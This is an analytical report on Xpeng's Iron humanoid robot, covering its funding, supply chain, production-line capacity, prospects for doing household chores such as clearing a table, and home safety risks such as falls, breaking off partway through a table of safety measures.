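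Xpeng builds many of its cars at two large plants in China. The first can finish a car every 90 seconds with 389 industrial robots, according to 32cars.ru's *How Xpeng's smart factories produce 1 million electric vehicles*. The second opened in Guangzhou in 2023, covers 126 hectares and can build anything from saloons to minivans. 孙 (2026) reported in *小鹏集团三季度净亏8.7亿元，机器人明年将进门店试用* that Xpeng also has a manufacturing partnership with Magna in Austria and builds cars in Malaysia and Indonesia.

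Xpeng still made a net loss of 870 million yuan in the third quarter, more than twice its loss a year earlier. But it held 45.4 billion yuan in cash and deposits at the end of September, according to 金融界's *小鹏集团第三季度总收入242.8亿元同比增长19.1%，净亏损8.7亿元* (2026). It can therefore afford a robot programme for some years. He Xiaopeng wants the car business to become profitable and pay for the company's other AI projects.

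### Money and staff

Xpeng is spending close to 3 billion yuan on Iron in 2026. Gasgoo describes this as research and development, while 智东西 describes it as investment in the robot business, which could also include the production line. The whole group spent about the same amount on research and development in the third quarter alone, 2.85 billion yuan, according to the Beijing business daily 北京商报's *小鹏营收交付双增 盈利仍待规模兑现* (2026).

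He Xiaopeng also said that nearly 10,000 hardware, software and production staff from the car business were supporting the robot. They can't all be working on it full-time and paid from the robot's budget, since three billion yuan divided among 10,000 people is 300,000 yuan each, with nothing left for parts, machinery or computing. Most of them probably help with Iron alongside their work on cars. This is still an advantage over a start-up, because Xpeng can borrow a motor specialist or a purchasing manager for a month, while a start-up would have to hire one.

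The robot unit's senior director for product planning, Shi Xiaoxin, resigned shortly before He Xiaopeng took over the unit in June, Chen reported.

The unit raised more than $900 million in August 2026 at a valuation of over $6.3 billion. IDG Capital led the round, Gaorong Ventures took part, and Tencent and Alibaba joined as strategic investors, according to XPENG's *More than $900 million raised* (2026). Xpeng keeps a majority stake. The money was worth roughly 6 billion yuan at the exchange rate of the time, or two years of spending at the 2026 rate. Xpeng plans to spend it on research, AI training, data collection, production facilities and expansion abroad.

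The investors can ask for their shares to be bought back if the unit has not gone public on acceptable terms within seven years. That period runs until 2033, so the clause puts hardly any pressure on the timetable for bringing Iron into homes, although *具身智能泡沫褪去，车企“造人”要过三道生死关* (杨, 2026), a critical article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, treats it as a sign that Xpeng's time is limited.

### What carries over from cars

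Brian Gu expects Xpeng to reuse its chips, AI models and development tools in the robot, and to benefit from its experience controlling costs and managing suppliers (孙, 2026, *小鹏集团董事长何小鹏：人形机器人售价或超30万元，利润率瞄准50%*).

This is simplest for the Turing chip, which Iron and the cars share. He Xiaopeng told investors in November 2025 that Volkswagen had also chosen the chip for cars it is developing with Xpeng, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *XPENG Q3 2025 Earnings Report* (2025). Gu is open to selling the chip to other robot makers.

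The AI models carry over less completely. He Xiaopeng told the same investors that cars and humanoids share a model of the physical world and the computing infrastructure behind it. Recognising a child, judging the distance to a table and predicting where someone will walk next are useful to both. But a driving model only has to steer, accelerate and brake. In *小鹏造机器人，没有订单也可以先量产* (宋, 2026), He Xiaopeng says that a car has at most three or four degrees of freedom, against Iron's 76, and that the robot's "brain" is different from a car's. Xpeng can reuse its data centres and training software for the robot's movements, but has to collect most of the movement data from scratch.

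Xpeng's car and powertrain engineers helped to develop the November 2025 version of Iron. They know how to wind, cool and control electric motors, but an electric car has one or a few large motors, while a humanoid needs dozens of small ones that fit inside its limbs. Xpeng is also familiar with battery charging, temperature control and crash protection, but Iron uses solid-state cells rather than the lithium iron phosphate cells in Xpeng's extended-range X9 minivan.

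杨 reports that 85% of the robot's supply chain overlaps with that of the cars, including motors, batteries, control computers and cooling. The rest consists of the hands, the smallest joints, the wiring in the wrists and fingers, and the skin. The 85% can't be a share of the robot's cost, because 杨 also reports that hands alone make up about a quarter of a typical humanoid's hardware cost, more than the remaining 15%. It is probably a share of suppliers or types of part, so it understates how much of the robot's cost goes to parts Xpeng has to source in new ways.

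Quality control may be Xpeng's most valuable contribution. Xinhua reported that humanoid makers have mostly built small batches with a lot of manual work. At that scale, an engineer can adjust each robot by hand until it works, but this becomes impractical at 1,000 a month. A car plant tests parts at each stage and keeps records. With the same system, Xpeng could identify which robots contain a batch of joints that fails six months later. 创业最前线's *IRON走下产线，小鹏把汽车能力装进另一种智能体* (2026) argues that consistent quality may matter more for humanoids than the best performance of a single prototype.

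To illustrate why consistency is difficult, He Xiaopeng has said that when engineers slightly changed the field of view of the camera in Iron's head, they also had to change the settings for shaking hands, bending down and every hand movement, 杨 reports. On a production line, if one robot's camera sits a degree lower than another's, software that works on the first may make the second miss what it reaches for, unless the factory measures and corrects the difference.

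### Parts that cars do not supply

Much of the difficulty is in the actuators. A motor small enough to fit inside an arm spins fast but with little turning force (torque), while a joint has to move slowly and with force. A gear reducer lowers the speed and raises the torque. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the joint turns at a hundredth of the motor's speed and, ignoring friction, with a hundred times its torque.

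Many robot joints use a strain-wave reducer, also called a harmonic drive. A thin steel cup with teeth on the outside sits inside a rigid ring with teeth on the inside. An oval plug turns inside the cup and presses it against the ring at two opposite points. The ring has two more teeth than the cup, so each full turn of the plug shifts the cup by only two teeth. If the cup has 200 teeth, the plug has to turn 100 times to turn the joint once.

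This design is compact and has almost no play, but the cup bends every time the motor turns. The steel has to survive many millions of bends without cracking, and the manufacturer has to cut the teeth very accurately because small errors grow along the limb. A tenth of a degree of play at the shoulder moves a hand 60 cm away by about a millimetre, and the elbow and wrist add further errors. An electric car usually needs one reducer per motor, with a ratio of around 10 to 1, and drivers don't notice a tenth of a degree of play in a wheel.

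A screw-driven actuator pushes and pulls in a straight line. Its motor turns a threaded rod, which moves a nut that bends a knee or ankle through a lever. In the toughest kind, the planetary roller screw, a ring of small threaded rollers between the rod and the nut spreads the load, which helps the screw withstand the shock of each footstep. The rollers share the load evenly only if their threads match to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. Manufacturers usually achieve this by grinding hardened steel, which is slow and requires specialised machines, so they would have to buy more machines to double their output. Some cars have screws in their steering or brakes, but only a few each. It is unclear how many of Iron's joints are driven by screws.

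Joints, hands and screws together account for at least 70% of a typical humanoid's hardware cost, according to 杨. These are industry estimates, not figures from Xpeng's accounts, but they show that the most expensive parts are ones a humanoid doesn't share with a car.

The hands have all these problems in the smallest space. Iron's two hands together have 42 degrees of freedom, and each finger needs motors or cables, sensors, and wires that bend whenever the finger does. 杨 notes that manufacturers are still trying several designs and have not settled on a standard one. A supplier that invests in machines for one design may find its customers have moved to another. Fitting the wiring through the wrist still takes a lot of manual work.

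Iron's touch-sensing skin has to stretch over moving joints while more than 1,500 sensing points stay connected and give consistent readings. The skin covers a second soft layer, which imitates muscle and varies in firmness, 智东西 reported. Soft material folds, slips and stretches, so it is much harder to fit automatically than the rigid metal parts that industrial machines handle well. A technician replacing a joint probably has to get through both layers first.

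Xpeng developed Iron's joints, hands, chips and operating system itself. He Xiaopeng says no other company in China has done all of this in-house, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Robots Enter Mass Production Sprint Phase*. Xpeng still relies on outside suppliers for parts, including reducers, screws, sensors and battery cells. It signed agreements with suppliers in September 2026, 孙 reported from the November earnings call, but their names are undisclosed. Those companies had about four months, from September to January, to prepare for volume production.

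### The factory and its line

Xpeng announced the robot factory on 25 February 2026. The site is in Guangtang Science and Technology Innovation City, a development in Guangzhou's Tianhe District. Reports agree on a figure of about 110,000 square metres but disagree about what it measures. Monika's *XPENG to build full-chain humanoid robot mass production base in Guangzhou* gives it as the area of the whole industrial park, Gasgoo's *XPENG Officially Establishes Full-Chain Mass Production Base for Humanoid Robots* as the size of the factory, and MarkLines' *XPeng to break ground on humanoid robot production site in Guangzhou* as the total floor area of the production site. If Monika is right, the factory could be much smaller than 110,000 square metres.

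The 50,000 square metres mentioned in some coverage refer to Xpeng's data factory, not to the assembly site.

humanoid.guide's *XPeng commissions production line for IRON humanoid robot* places the line that opened in September in Guangzhou, without naming the district. Xpeng had broken ground in Tianhe only that February. Either it built and equipped the first part of the factory in about seven months, or the first line is in another building.

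Xpeng's own team designed and built the production line, according to TechNode's *XPeng puts humanoid robot production line into operation* (2026). The line has no hoists or conveyor belts and covers production from component assembly to the finished robot, according to *全球第一条！小鹏人形机器人自动化产线启用：机器人造机器人成真* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 快科技. Without a belt that moves everything at once, Xpeng should find it easier to rearrange the stations when the robot's design changes.

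Machines carry out more than 80% of the line's core processes. Xpeng has not defined "core", so the automated share of all the work could be lower. Gasgoo mentions a "fully automated assembly line" in its account of the AI Day, but 杨 says the hands, small joints, wiring and skin still need a lot of human labour. If 杨 is right, people would do the slowest and most delicate jobs, and those jobs could limit the speed of the whole line.

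The design may also have changed recently. 快科技 gave the robot on the September line the same height and weight as the first Iron of 2024, which was taller and heavier than the one Xpeng presented in November. The site may have repeated old figures. But if Xpeng did shorten the robot after the line opened, it would have had to alter and retest the equipment that holds the parts in place.

孙 reported from the earnings call that He Xiaopeng wants to sell standardised robots to small businesses, and later to households, instead of relying on custom projects for big companies. This should help the factory a great deal, because it can build the same body for every customer and use software to adapt it to their needs.

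### How many robots one line could make

Xpeng built the line to finish one robot every 150 seconds at full capacity, according to *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* (Faisal, 2026). This figure comes from a single secondary source, but it fits well with Xpeng's other plans, as the calculation below shows.

Cycle time is the gap between one finished robot and the next, and each robot takes far longer than that to build. If the line had 60 stations and each robot spent 150 seconds at every one, assembly would take two and a half hours, with 60 robots in progress at once. Any step that took longer than 150 seconds would need several stations working in parallel. For example, if every finished robot had to walk and move its hands for an hour before leaving, the factory would need 24 test bays.

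At one robot every 150 seconds:

- 3,600 seconds ÷ 150 = 24 robots an hour
- 24 × 8 hours = 192 robots in a shift
- 192 × 250 working days = 48,000 robots a year

This is very close to the expected final output of 50,000 a year in the June 2026 roadmap. One line working one shift would also cover the tens of thousands of robots that Gu wants to sell in 2027. Humanoid makers worldwide shipped about 22,000 robots in the first half of 2026, according to 杨, so a single Xpeng line at full speed would outproduce the whole industry at its 2026 rate.

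A new line does not run at full speed, though. The first reason is yield, which here means the share of robots that pass every test without repair. 杨 puts yield at 60% to 75% for humanoids made in small batches, compared with over 95% at an established car plant.

The yield is so low because Iron has many parts that all have to work. Suppose it has one actuator for each of its 76 degrees of freedom, and 99.5% of actuators work after assembly. The chance that all 76 work is 0.995 to the power of 76, or about 68%. To raise that to 95%, Xpeng would have to reduce faults from one actuator in 200 to about one in 1,500. This calculation leaves out faults in the skin, cameras, battery and wiring.

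The line also loses time when machines jam, tools wear out, or engineers stop it to fix a newly discovered fault. Parts can run out too. At full speed, one shift would use 384 hands, 576 Turing chips and more than 14,000 actuators, and a robot missing one finger joint can't leave the factory.

The table shows the combined effect, using yields in line with Yang's figures and illustrative values for the other percentages. It counts every robot that fails a test as lost, which is too pessimistic because Xpeng would repair most of them.

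| Conditions | Robots per working day | Robots per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, no losses | 192 | 48,000 |
| Established line: runs 90% of the time, 95% yield | 164 | About 41,000 |
| New line: runs 70% of the time, 70% yield | 94 | About 23,500 |
| New line, with parts for only half of its output | 47 | About 11,800 |
| As above, with a robot every five minutes | 24 | About 5,900 |

A new line with ordinary start-up problems could still make more than 20,000 robots a year, just enough to match Gu's figure. If parts arrived for only half of those robots, it would make slightly under 1,000 a month. The supply of reducers, screws and hands therefore matters at least as much as the speed of the line.

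Xpeng's output will also start low and rise. Suppose it increases by the same number of robots each month, starting from zero before January 2027. To reach 20,000 by the end of the year, Xpeng would have to make about 260 in January, 1,500 in June and 3,100 in December. The December rate is about three-quarters of the line's full speed, after less than a year of production. This is possible, but it leaves little time to fix a serious problem with a part. A second shift would help if Xpeng could get enough parts.

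Xpeng is already behind on its output target. In July 2026, the company told the South China Morning Post that it expected to produce more than 1,000 robots a month by the end of the year, Ren reported, but mass production will now start in January. Missing that target matters more than the small delay to the start date because it affects how many robots Xpeng makes.

Xpeng could also make more robots than it can place. It had 731 stores at the end of September. At full speed, the line could produce two robots for each store, or 1,462 in total, in eight working days. The first trial will involve only some of the stores. 宋 had found no disclosed figure for outside orders by 26 November. Faisal mentions a first purchase order at the Guangzhou Auto Show, but not how many robots it was for. Unless many more orders follow, Xpeng will have good reason to run the line slowly in 2027, so low output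 that year would not prove that the factory was failing.

About 400 robots might go to consumers in 2027. The line could make that many in just over two shifts at full speed, or in 17 working days under the worst conditions in the table. Manufacturing capacity is therefore very unlikely to stop Xpeng from putting a few hundred robots in homes by late 2028.

### How Xpeng's car production has grown

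Xpeng's recent cars have reached high volumes quickly. The GX averaged more than 7,000 deliveries a month in the third quarter of 2026. The MONA L03 passed 20,000 in October, and Xpeng was still adding capacity for it. The MONA L05 went on sale on 29 October, and He Xiaopeng expected it to exceed 10,000 deliveries in its first month and have the fastest production increase in the company's history, 北京商报 reported.

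The totals for all models show an earlier jump. They come from XPENG (2025) and, for 2026, from 黄.

| Period | Deliveries | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2024 | 30,207 | 10,069 |
| July to September 2024 | 46,533 | 15,511 |
| October to December 2024 | 91,507 | 30,502 |
| July to September 2025 | 116,007 | 38,669 |
| July to September 2026 | 118,390 | 39,463 |
| November 2026 (expected) | Over 60,000 | |

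Xpeng's car deliveries tripled between the second and fourth quarters of 2024, when it launched its MONA series. Two years later the series was still averaging more than 14,000 deliveries a month. Xpeng can raise output fast when it has a popular product, but its total deliveries in the third quarter of 2026 were only 2% higher than a year earlier.

Gu's target would be easy to meet if Iron matched the L05's 10,000 in the first month, but Xpeng could build the L05 with the experience, equipment and suppliers it had from earlier cars. Most of the L05's parts do the same job as those in any other electric car, and Xpeng already had hundreds of stores to sell it in.

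He Xiaopeng compares Iron to the G3, Xpeng's 2018 car, which is a much less encouraging precedent. The company's first plant reached 10,000 cars in 2019 and 300,000 by June 2023, according to 32cars.ru. 杨 counts eight years from the G3's debut until Xpeng was reliably delivering cars in large numbers. That seems too long, since Xpeng had already delivered over 90,000 cars in one quarter by the end of 2024, but reaching that level still took about six years.

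Xpeng is probably better prepared to mass-produce Iron than it was to mass-produce the G3, but it will probably have more trouble getting parts. In 2018, it was a start-up that had never mass-produced anything, whereas it now has experienced staff, plenty of cash and suppliers who take it seriously. However, the car industry already knew how to make cars, so Xpeng could buy proven steering racks, seats and brakes for the G3. It cannot yet buy a proven human-sized hand with 21 degrees of freedom for Iron.

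If Xpeng built Iron at the G3's pace, it would have made about 10,000 robots by the end of Iron's first full year. Gu's "tens of thousands" implies at least 20,000, but 10,000 would still leave more than enough for a home pilot.

### The goal of a million robots

Reports differ on whether He Xiaopeng's goal is to sell a million robots in 2030 alone or in total by then. Ren's article gives the second version and traces it to November 2025.

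On the earnings call of 17 November 2025, He Xiaopeng said that by 2030 Xpeng "could sell over 1 million units annually", according to MarketBeat's English transcript. The Chinese original also refers to annual sales, so the goal is a million robots a year. He introduced it with "I envision", which makes it an aspiration rather than a forecast investors could rely on.

The two versions would require similar growth. Suppose Xpeng sells 20,000 robots in 2027 and multiplies its sales by the same factor every year. To sell a million in 2030 alone, it would need a factor of about 3.7, with sales of 74,000 in 2028 and 271,000 in 2029. To reach a total of a million by the end of 2030, it would need a factor of about 3.3 and would still have to sell around 700,000 in the final year.

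Making a million robots a year would take 21 lines like the first one, each running one shift a day at full speed. Seven lines running around the clock could in theory make as many, but that would leave no time for maintenance. Xpeng could probably build enough lines, since it has already built two large car plants. Its suppliers would have a harder task, because they would need to deliver two million hands a year, with 42 million degrees of freedom in total, and the industry has not yet agreed on how to make a robot hand.

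Xpeng built its millionth car in November 2025, about seven years after launching the G3. At the record rate it forecasts for the last quarter of 2026, it would deliver just under 700,000 cars in a year. To meet He Xiaopeng's goal, Xpeng would have to sell more robots than that in 2030, the fourth year of robot production.

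## Whether Iron can do housework unaided

Clearing a table and loading the dishwasher would be a good test for Iron because it combines most of what housework requires: finding things, carrying them, handling them gently and putting them in the right place. Reports of Iron's appearances in November 2026 don't mention it doing this or any similar chore.

### What clearing a table requires

Suppose four people leave 20 items on the table after dinner: four each of plates, bowls, glasses, knives and forks. To clear them, a robot has to:

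1. Recognise the objects, including transparent glasses and a fork half hidden by a napkin, and leave the phone and the wooden salad bowl where they are.
2. Plan the order of work. It has to open the dishwasher, check that the dishes already inside are dirty, and scrape off leftovers before it loads anything.
3. Walk to the kitchen with its hands full, around chairs that people have pushed back.
4. Grasp each item. A fork lies flat and has to be prised up with the fingertips, while a glass needs a grip firm enough to hold it and gentle enough not to break it.
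5. Place each item. A plate has to slide between prongs a few centimetres apart, without hitting the plate next to it.
6. Notice mistakes and mend them, such as a dropped knife or a bowl that blocks the spray arm.

Planning is probably the easiest part, since any good chatbot can list the steps for loading a dishwasher. Grasping and placing are harder because the robot has to succeed with every item.

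As with the 20-action load of laundry, a robot that moves 99% of items from the table to the rack correctly would finish the whole job about 82% of the time, and one that manages 95% would finish it only about 36% of the time. If grasping and placing are counted as separate steps with those same success rates, the job has 40 steps and the chances fall to 67% and 13%.

The robot is more likely to clear the table if it can repair its mistakes. If *p* is the chance that it gets an item right the first time and *r* is the share of mistakes it repairs, the chance of clearing all 20 items is (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*)²⁰.

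| Items right first time | Mistakes repaired | Dinners cleared completely |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 36% |
| 95% | Four in five | 82% |
| 99% | None | 82% |
| 99% | Four in five | 96% |
| 99.9% | None | 98% |

A robot that gets 95% of items right and fixes four out of five mistakes ends up with as many items right as one that gets 99% right and fixes none, but some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be fixed.

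The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but a robot that misjudges one glass will probably misjudge the other three. Its failures would therefore cluster in homes with glasses that are hard to handle and be rarer elsewhere.

The type of mistake also matters to the owner. If Iron handled each item correctly 99% of the time and didn't correct its mistakes, a family that eats dinner at home every day would see about six mistakes a month. Most people could tolerate picking up six dropped forks, but not losing six broken glasses.

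### How Iron turns a request into movement

Xpeng divides Iron's control software into three layers, according to TechWeb's *物理AI走向完整智能体竞争，小鹏发布图灵具身智能架构* (2026), which closely follows the company's own account. System 2 interprets the goal, reasons about it and plans the task. System 1 chooses actions based on the robot's surroundings and the state of its body. System 0 controls the body in real time.

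If someone asked Iron to clear the table, System 2 might choose the top rack of the dishwasher for the glasses. System 1 would work out how to reach for the first glass, and System 0 would keep adjusting the motors as the arm moved. If the glass slipped, System 0 could tighten the grip at once. Information also travels back up to System 2, which would have to make a new plan if the glass fell.

This is a sensible design for a robot that has to correct its own mistakes, but TechWeb gives no figures for how often Iron does so.

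The architecture grew out of the second-generation vision-language-action model in Xpeng's cars. That model turns camera images into actions without first describing the scene in words, according to Inside China Auto's *XPeng Announces Robotaxis, Updated ADAS, New Robot, and New Flying Car*. Skipping that step saves time and should also suit manual work, because it is hard to describe how firmly to hold a wet plate.

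The 2025 version of Iron combined this kind of model with two others, a vision-language model and one that Xpeng called "Vision – Language – Thinking". In the production version, a system named IRON VLM combines sight, sound and context to understand people and choose the robot's expressions. 爱范儿's *小鹏集团亮相2026广州车展* (2026) reports that the system can also search online and store what it finds locally, which Iron uses to answer questions about cars.

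Iron's on-board computing matters for housework because waiting for a distant data centre could take up much of the time a robot has to react. A glass dropped from 90 cm, for example, hits the floor in less than half a second.

Iron's sensors also have good specifications. It has four cameras, an ultrasonic sensor and nine microphones, and its arm joints can detect a turning force of less than 0.03 newton metres, according to 智东西. That is about the turning force that two sheets of paper would exert on the elbow if held in a hand 30 cm away. While the arm is moving, its weight and friction will make such a small force hard to detect.

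快科技's *小鹏IRON人形机器人配备1:1灵巧手* (2026) reports that each of Iron's hands has 375 touch sensors. A human hand has about 45 times as many receptors for light touch. Iron may need far fewer than that to load a dishwasher, but Brooks's argument about touch applies to how well it can use the sensors it has.

### What Xpeng trains it on

Xpeng trains Iron's skills in its Robot Data Factory, which covers 50,000 square metres and has about 250 scenarios. That is an average of 200 square metres per scenario, enough for a full-size flat. It is unclear how many of the scenarios, if any, involve housework.

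Robots do real tasks there to practise making contact with objects, handling them and coordinating the whole body. Xpeng then processes the data and checks the results with tools it developed for its cars, TechWeb reports.

Xpeng's cars can supply tools for Iron but not much of the data, because the video used to train their driving model shows roads rather than hands. Xpeng trained the second-generation model on nearly 100 million clips, which it equates to 65,000 years of human driving, according to Inside China Auto. The 65,000 years can't be the running time of the clips, because each would have to last almost six hours. It may be how long a driver would need to meet as many different situations.

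Xpeng also says that AI agents now run the training loop for the latest version of its driving model, making the loop 10 to 12 times faster. Doing the same for Iron would shorten the wait for each new model, but physical tasks, such as picking up a thousand plates, would still take a robot as long as before.

Data from other machines could help fill the gap. The day before the AI Day, Xpeng launched WorldGPT, a "world action model" that learns from robot arms and boats made by other companies, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Wants a Cut of the Global Machine Economy* (2026). Data from the arms is probably more relevant than data from the boats to chores such as washing dishes.

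Xpeng is opening a platform where partners can adapt Iron's existing skills, develop new ones and test them for a particular job, Monika reported. Another company could in principle write a dishwashing skill for Iron, though it would face the same shortage of data. Xpeng also announced a research centre in Hong Kong that will work with local universities on robotics and general-purpose AI.

### What Iron has shown in public

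At the AI Day on 25 November, Iron picked up a microphone, introduced itself and took questions from Chinese and foreign journalists, including whether it or He Xiaopeng was cleverer and where it would like to travel in Britain. When He Xiaopeng asked what colour he was wearing, Iron looked at him and answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *小鹏IRON无需人工遥控完成随机问答* (2026). Xpeng said it had not recorded any of this in advance.

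The journalists could judge whether the answers fitted their questions. If Xpeng had not seen the questions beforehand, the answers could not have been recorded in advance, though a hidden operator could have given them.

Even if there was no operator, the demonstration shows little about housework. For years, AI models have been able to hold a conversation and name the colour of a jacket. Iron also had to grasp and hold the microphone, which is more relevant, but a microphone is light, dry and shaped for holding.

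Xpeng also said that Iron could get angry, but the robot was only ever gracious in the live demonstration, according to *Xpeng's New Iron Humanoid Robot Isn't A Toy* (Adorno, 2026).

Xpeng's claims about Iron's hands are more relevant to dishes. The company says they can perform 33 types of operation, including pinching, twisting, pushing and inserting. 智东西 reported that Iron can pick up a crisp and take out an egg, and 快科技 reported that it can also write, spin a pen and turn a Rubik's cube. It is unclear whether the audience saw Iron turn the cube live or on video.

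The crisp and the egg are the best evidence so far that Iron could handle crockery, because they break if the grip is too strong. The Rubik's cube probably takes more skill, because the fingers have to turn part of an object while holding the rest. But unlike crockery, a cube is always the same size and shape, and the robot doesn't have to carry it through a kitchen and fit it into a rack.

A demonstration is also weak evidence of reliability. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time has about a 50% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Iron would have to handle about 300 items in a row, or 15 dinners' worth, without a mistake before an observer could be 95% confident that it gets at least 99% right.

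Two days later, Iron had a longer test at the Guangzhou Auto Show, where the eight robots were scheduled to work on Xpeng's stand during all opening hours, 爱范儿 reported. A noisy hall full of strangers is harder to control than a stage, and working the whole show would expose weaknesses that a short appearance could hide. But Xpeng still ran the stand, and the work needed the same skills as before.

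Xpeng had claimed much more in August, when it announced the robot unit's new funding. It said Iron could complete complex work without remote operation and plan long tasks by itself, according to 凤凰网科技's *何小鹏回应机器人业务获融资* (2026). If that included housework, a video of Iron clearing a table would have been an obvious thing to show in November.

### What He Xiaopeng says it cannot do yet

He Xiaopeng was more modest at the AI Day, where he said that Iron's hands were at an early stage and that it could not yet use many tools, 智东西 reported. Loading a dishwasher requires few tools, but cooking, ironing and cleaning a bathroom require several.

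Xpeng is also still developing Iron's sense of touch, including the ability to detect pressure, friction, the position of a contact, shifts in an object's centre of gravity, impacts and slipping. A robot carrying a stack of greasy plates would need nearly all of these. In December, He Xiaopeng called touch the main remaining technical challenge.

Iron cannot work in the rain, but this matters less in a home, except for outdoor chores such as bringing in the washing. Protection against splashes may be enough for loading a dishwasher. Washing up by hand would be riskier, and rubber gloves might not solve the problem. He Xiaopeng told Adorno that clothing could block the robot's sensors, reduce its sense of touch and interfere with its cooling. Gloves would probably do the same to its hands.

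Set against the six parts of the chore, the evidence is strongest for walking and weakest for placing.

| Part of the chore | What Iron has shown, or Xpeng has claimed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | Named a clothing colour on stage | Cluttered tables, transparent and half-hidden objects |
| Planning | Xpeng claims that it can plan long tasks | A complete household task in public |
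| Walking | Shown repeatedly; Xpeng says it also manages carpet, tiles and stairs | Walking through a home with dishes in its hands |
| Grasping | Microphone on stage; crisps and eggs, according to Xpeng | Wet, greasy and flat objects, many times in a row |
| Placing | "Inserting" is among its 33 operations | Loading a rack that is already partly full |
| Mending mistakes | Xpeng says it can report problems and ask for help | Repairing a mistake without help |

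The last row is especially important for unaided work. When something blocks its way, Iron can contact an administrator. That is useful in a shop, but if the robot did it at every dinner, its owner would only be trading one chore for another.

### How long it can work between charges

The battery is unlikely to be the problem. If Iron can work for 90 minutes after each 20-minute charge, it could work roughly 19 hours and 40 minutes a day with 13 charges.

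A household would need far less. Even if Iron took 45 minutes to clear the table, it would use half a charge and could recharge while the family watched television. Iron can find its charger with the camera in its head and return to work once it has recharged.

Xpeng gave these figures without specifying what the robot was doing for those 90 minutes. Standing beside a car and talking probably uses less energy than carrying dishes. But if housework halved the working time to 45 minutes, Iron would still be available for about 69% of the day.

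### What tests of other household robots found

Other robots have attempted parts of this chore. In April 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence published *π0.5*, which tested whether a robot could tidy homes it had never seen. The robots had wheels, two arms and simple grippers. The company collected about 400 hours of data from such robots in around 100 homes, but nearly 98% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including other types of robot and the web.

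The company then took the robots to three new homes and had them put dishes in the sink, clothes in a basket and objects in a drawer. The model did about as well as one that had trained in the test homes. This is encouraging for Xpeng because it suggests a robot can cope with an unfamiliar kitchen without data from thousands of homes. It also suggests that Xpeng should collect data in many real homes, not only in one large building.

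The test did not require much dexterity, though. A sink accepts a plate at almost any angle, unlike a dishwasher rack.

Physical Intelligence followed this in November 2025 with *π\*0.6*, which learned from its own attempts and from people's corrections. Its tasks included folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, learning this way more than doubled the amount of work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. This supports Xpeng's argument that robots improve with experience on the job, provided that the job includes the skill they need to learn.

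Results were much worse for longer chores. Stanford University's BEHAVIOR benchmark simulates 1,000 household activities. Its 2025 competition used 50 of them and gave teams 10,000 demonstrations recorded by people controlling the simulated robot. The winning team adapted the *π0.5* model and scored 26%, even with partial credit for unfinished chores.

The same model could therefore tidy a real bedroom it had never seen but fail most of the benchmark's tasks. Part of the difference may come from the simulation, which doesn't reproduce contact between objects perfectly. But many of the benchmark's chores also had more steps, and errors add up over those steps in a real home as well as in a simulator.

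These results are from 2025, and robot models have had a year to improve since then. But in August 2026, Wang Xingxing of Unitree, one of the leading humanoid makers, said his company's robots still needed retraining for every new task. General housework had therefore probably not become easy for robots by then.

### What Iron might manage by 2028

Iron has a harder job than the robots in these tests. It has to coordinate 21 degrees of freedom in each hand, while a simple gripper only has to open and close. It also has to keep its balance on two legs when it leans over a table or lifts a pile of plates. But its fingers could eventually do things that are awkward with a gripper, such as picking up a fork and turning it round in the hand. For the first few chores, the extra difficulty will probably outweigh this benefit.

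By late 2028, Iron could plausibly clear a table in a home where it had learned the kitchen, working slowly and with someone available to help when it got stuck. Xpeng could make this easier by choosing the dishwasher and crockery. Folding towels or putting clothes in a basket would be easier still, because a failed attempt breaks nothing.

Iron would have to improve faster to do the whole job unaided every night. Suppose, generously, that it could already put 95% of items into the rack correctly, and that Xpeng halved the failure rate every eight months. After two years, Iron would get 99.4% of items right and clear the table completely after 88% of dinners. The family would still find something wrong about once every eight days. If Iron started at 80%, the same rate of improvement would bring it to only 97.5%, and it would clear the table completely after 60% of dinners.

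These rates of progress are possible, since Physical Intelligence roughly halved some failure rates with a single new training method. Repeating that three times is harder, because the remaining mistakes tend to be unusual ones, for which there is the least data. Xpeng has not disclosed how well Iron does any household chore now or how fast it is improving. It could show Iron's current ability by letting journalists watch it clear up after 15 dinners.

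## Safety, privacy and the law for a robot at home

A family with Iron at home would need to know what happens when it falls. Iron fell on 31 January 2026, at its first appearance in a shopping mall. It had walked to the middle of a stage in Shenzhen and turned to face the crowd, and it lost its balance as it lifted an arm (Ngo, 2026, *China’s Xpeng humanoid robot faceplants during public debut*). Staff rushed forward but could not stop it from landing on its face. It couldn't get up, and staff had to carry it away, according to The Standard's *Xpengs first humanoid robot falls and fails to get up during debut*.

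He Xiaopeng compared the fall to a child learning to walk, TechNode (2026) reported. The production Iron weighs 62 kg, while a toddler weighs about 12 kg. Many Chinese internet users were more worried about the spectators and criticised the safety arrangements at such crowded events, according to Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding*.

### Why switching Iron off could make it fall

Iron has to keep adjusting its ankles, knees and hips to stay upright, even when it is standing still, whereas a robot on four wheels doesn't fall over when its motors are off. An industrial arm can usually stop safely by cutting the power and clamping its brakes, but a walking robot that loses power in mid-step falls. Locking its joints wouldn't help, because a stiff body topples once its weight is no longer above its feet.

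If Iron fell like a uniform pole 170 cm long, starting from a lean of five degrees, it would hit the floor after about 1.2 seconds, with its head moving at 7 metres per second (25 km/h). The fall would release about 500 joules, as much as dropping a 62 kg weight from 85 cm, and could badly injure a small child.

A safer stop happens in stages. The robot stops walking and moving its arms but keeps balancing, then kneels or sits, and cuts the power only once it is down. This works if the danger comes from what the robot is doing, such as walking towards a child. It may not work if the battery, a leg motor or the balance software has failed, because the robot needs all of them to sit down.

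When Iron can't prevent a fall, it bends its knees and goes down softly, 凤凰网科技 reported from the AI Day. If Iron lowered itself to half its height before toppling, its head would hit the floor at about 5 metres per second instead of 7, and the fall would release half as much energy. Bending the knees would help much less on stairs, where a tumble down a whole flight, with a drop of 2.7 metres, could add about 1,600 joules.

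### What Xpeng's safety measures cover

Xpeng's other measures deal with different risks. The table combines accounts from 凤凰网科技 and Gasgoo. The last column is this report's assessment, not Xpeng's.

| Measure | Risk it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Balance control | A push, a slip or an uneven floor | A push that is too strong, or a failed leg motor |
| Soft fall with bent knees | Toppling from full height | Stairs, or a person underneath |
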